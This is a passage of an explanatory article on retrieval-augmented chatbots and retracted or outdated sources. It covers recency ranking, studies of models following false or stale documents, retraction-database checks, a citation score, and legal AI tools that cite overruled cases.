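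| Search method | Found a current document | Found an outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Relevance and date | 70.2% | 49.5% |

Their date adjustment used a bell-shaped curve. In its simplest form, this kind of scoring is

final score = relevance × exp(−age² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly older documents lose ground. The example below takes σ as ten years and uses invented relevance scores for three documents about soy labels. The review is also invented.

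| Document | Age in 2026 | Relevance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2002 paper | 24 years | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The 2017 retraction notice | 9 years | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A 2024 review repeating the claim | 2 years | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Ranking newer documents higher moves a retraction notice above the paper it retracts, but a newer review that repeats the paper's claim can rank above both. Recency helps with questions such as who coaches a football team, because a newer document is more likely to name the current coach. But scientists go on citing retracted papers for years, so the newest article on a subject may repeat a claim that an older notice withdrew.

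Favouring recent documents can also worsen answers to questions that don't depend on the date. An and colleagues tested an existing date-based method that raised a re-ranker's score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered its score on stable facts from 61 to 40. Carefully chosen written instructions did better, with scores of 79 on changing facts and 59 on stable ones. Better ranking can help considerably, but a retraction flag is a more direct signal than a date.

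### When a document contradicts the model

Early experiments disagreed about whether models follow a document or rely on what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the documents used. In one study, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, often leaving details that no longer fitted, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In another, the false passages were fluent and consistent, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

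Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film. For each question, a program produced a one-sentence "document" with a wrong answer. When the sentence simply came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

In another version, the model first answered from what it had learned in training. It was then told that a new source disagreed, shown the false sentence and asked the question again. Claude now followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed it less often when the question was about a well-known subject, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of questions about the best-known ones.

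The instructions in the prompt mattered even more. Models followed the document nearly every time when instructed to use only that document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge.

Because of this tendency to follow documents, a model that has learned a false claim will probably accept a retrieved correction, but a model that has learned the correction will probably also accept a retrieved copy of the false claim. The experiment tested only the second case, since its documents were false. Its results also suggest that the most repeated claims may be the hardest to correct through retrieval, especially if the chatbot has stated the claim earlier in the conversation.

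A retrieved document can do harm without contradicting the model. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which adding an irrelevant passage made models abandon the answer they learned in training in more than 60% of cases. A search that returns only irrelevant passages could therefore make a chatbot leave out a retraction it would otherwise have mentioned.

### Old and current documents together

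Real searches often return an outdated document alongside the current one. Ouyang and colleagues gave models three passages at a time, one of which contained the current answer. The other two were either both irrelevant or included one with an outdated answer. Every passage had a date, and the researchers prompted the models to prefer the most recent information.

| Model | Correct, without an outdated passage | Correct, with one | Harmful, without an outdated passage | Harmful, with one |
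|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage at least tripled the rate of "harmful" answers in every model, meaning answers that were incorrect or misleading rather than admissions of uncertainty. The effect of passage order varied by model. Putting the newest first raised the largest model's share of correct answers to 88.4% but lowered Qwen's to 41.4%, so a fixed rule about order could help one model and harm another.

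These models are old and fairly small, but the problem persists. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 50 reversals of medical advice, keeping the evidence the same and changing only the date of the question, so that the evidence was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models could not consistently adjust how much they relied on the evidence, and outdated evidence led them to wrong answers on questions they otherwise got right. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models, according to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which summarises the work.

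Gracia's test on corrected European laws supports the same conclusion. Models needed dates and labels to tell the corrected and uncorrected versions apart, and giving only the law's name made no difference. When a model had earlier given the uncorrected version from its weights, it chose the corrected passage in 48% of cases without labels and in 91% with them. A clear label can therefore override a wrong answer the model learned in training, at least when both versions are in the prompt.

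Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about time, Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents. Every search method the researchers tried lowered the score, by up to 3.5 points, whereas giving the model the right documents raised it to 80.5. The researchers suspected that incomplete evidence about dates had misled the model.

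### Checking each paper before answering

A status check looks up every paper in a retraction database instead of leaving the model to notice a label. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that stays the same wherever a copy turns up. The check could work as follows:

1. Extract the DOI of each retrieved paper, or match its title and authors if it has none.
2. Look it up in the records of Crossref and Retraction Watch.
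3. Remove a retracted paper, or add the retraction, its date and the reason to the prompt.
4. After the model has written its answer, check every paper cited in it, because the model may have added some from its weights.

An ordinary program should check whether a paper has been retracted, since chatbots are unreliable at recognising retractions. Tay similarly recommends using fixed rules to insert the word "retracted" beside a citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. For uploaded PDFs, Tay suggests extracting the DOI and warning the user when the paper has been retracted, even if the file isn't marked.

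The check would catch the 2002 soy-label paper even in an old PDF, because the DOI leads to a current record. It would correctly not flag the 2001 article. The check should also give the reason for the retraction, because the 2002 paper was retracted for duplicate publication, and a bare "retracted" label could make the model dismiss the finding completely. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, already displays Retraction Watch's reasons beside the papers it flags.

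Companies had gone different distances towards such a check by September 2025, when MIT Technology Review asked them about retracted papers in their answers.

| Company | What it told the magazine |
|---|---|
| Consensus | It had begun using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch |
| Elicit | It removed papers that OpenAlex flagged as retracted and was still working on combining other sources |
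| Ai2 | Its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Perplexity | It did not claim to be completely accurate |

OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions about ChatGPT. These statements are more than a year old, so they describe the products as they were then.

Elicit's answer shows why a tool needs to check several databases for retractions. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2025) found that OpenAlex's single "is_retracted" field had mislabelled papers, so a tool that deleted everything with that flag could hide sound work. Databases also disagree about which papers are retracted, and checking several will still miss some. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told the magazine that the site's database is not comprehensive, because accurate records require people to enter every retraction by hand.

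Removing a retracted paper is simpler than labelling it, and Tay recommends removal as the default. Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant already do this. But a user who asks about the retracted paper itself needs the retraction notice, so Tay also proposes an optional mode that keeps the paper, labels it and passes the notice to the model.

### What the check cannot see

A status check applies to a whole document rather than to the individual claims in it. It would not flag a review article that used data from a retracted trial, unless the journal had retracted the review too. It would also miss an unretracted paper whose claim later evidence had refuted.

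*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily wears it out. A large replication in 2016 found little support for it. A research program that retrieved only the earlier studies could still propose new experiments based on the theory, and every paper it cited could pass a retraction check. Chauhan also argues that a search worded around a hypothesis tends to match supporting abstracts better than records of failed experiments, so the evidence that a retraction check can't provide may rank too low in the results to be noticed.

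MSK Library's *LibKey Now Flags Both First and Second Order Retractions* describes a library tool that flags both retracted papers and the papers that cite them. This would catch many reviews that used a retracted trial. It would also flag papers that mention the trial in passing or explain why it was wrong, so a flag is a reason to read the article rather than reject it. The tool would miss an article that took the claim from a review without citing the trial.

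### Chauhan's retraction-aware score

Chauhan proposes a score for how well a system avoids relying on retracted papers. It is meant for AI programs that search the literature, propose hypotheses and write up results, but it works for any answer with citations:

score = 1 − unflagged retracted citations / max(1, supporting citations)

The numerator counts retracted papers that the answer uses as support without a warning. The denominator counts only citations that support a claim, so adding irrelevant references can't improve the score. The "max" prevents division by zero when the answer has no such citations.

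If an answer has ten supporting citations, two of which are retracted, and it flags only one of those two, one retracted citation remains unflagged and the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The table shows how changes to that answer would affect the score.

| Answer | Unflagged retracted citations | Supporting citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| It flags both retracted papers | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
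| It cites ten more sound papers in support | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| It replaces the unflagged paper with a review repeating the claim | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| It makes the same claims without citations | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The fourth row shows why the score doesn't count indirect reliance. The advice to the snack company could be identical and rest on the same experiment, but the formula counts the review as sound because it has its own DOI and hasn't been retracted. The answer in the last row gets a perfect score because it doesn't show its sources. The score also treats a paper retracted for copying the same as one retracted for invented data.

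A high score means little on ordinary questions. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed may often score about 0.998 because few papers are retracted. The score is more useful on disputed subjects, where retracted papers are common. Even there, a fair test would also require someone to read the answer and check whether it relied on the withdrawn claims.

### Legal research tools

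Lawyers need the case that best matches their question and any later ruling that overturned it. A search for the legal test for abortion restrictions will find close matches in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision. The Court overruled *Casey* along with *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, but the text of *Casey* still reads like a clear answer to the question.

Legal research companies promised that retrieval would prevent such mistakes. Casetext advertised it as eliminating hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found errors that included relying on overruled or superseded law. The study's 2024 preprint reports that each tool hallucinated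 between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. These rates cover several kinds of hallucination, so they don't measure how often the tools relied on overruled cases.

Many people thought the first version of the study unfairly compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*. On 30 May 2024, the researchers released an update that included AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' main product for this purpose. The blog's headline indicates that hallucination rates were high for this product too, so adding it did not vindicate the company's claims.

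beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study's figures because they seem to come from older versions of the tools. It also reports that in April 2026 a court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product that the lawyers appear to have used after August 2025. Lawyers therefore still have to check the results, though one brief can't show how often the newer tools fail.

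A legal status check would look up each case in a citator before the model answered. It would repeat the citator's mistakes, and it would have to identify which part of a case a later court had rejected. Deleting outdated law from the index isn't safe, because a dispute about events in 2019 may depend on the law as it stood then. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Cymbler and colleagues, who found that searching only current texts can return the wrong version of a provision.

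### Retrieval compared with changing the weights

Retrieval is faster to correct than a model's weights, easier to reverse and easier to trace.

| | Retrieval | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A correction can take effect once the index or status record contains it | Developers have to prepare the edit or training data, change the model, test it and release it |
| Reversibility | Someone can restore or amend one record | Developers can restore an old copy of the model, but this also removes any later changes |
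| Traceability | A log can show which documents the model received | Nobody can easily find which training texts or edits produced an answer |

Reversibility matters because the status of a paper can change again. A journal may replace an expression of concern with a retraction, or republish a retracted paper with a corrected analysis. With retrieval, an engineer would update the record. If the engineer had edited the claim out of the model, they would have to edit the model again, and repeated edits can damage its other knowledge.

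A log of retrieved documents shows what was in the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from them. The model may have taken the answer from its weights and attached a citation that seemed to fit. The log does let someone open the documents and check whether they support the answer, which they couldn't do with the weights alone.

Retrieval also helps only when the model uses it. The chatbot might answer the snack company without searching, or a developer might install the model on a computer with no connection to an index. The model would then have only its parametric knowledge, which Thelwall found to be a poor guide to retractions.
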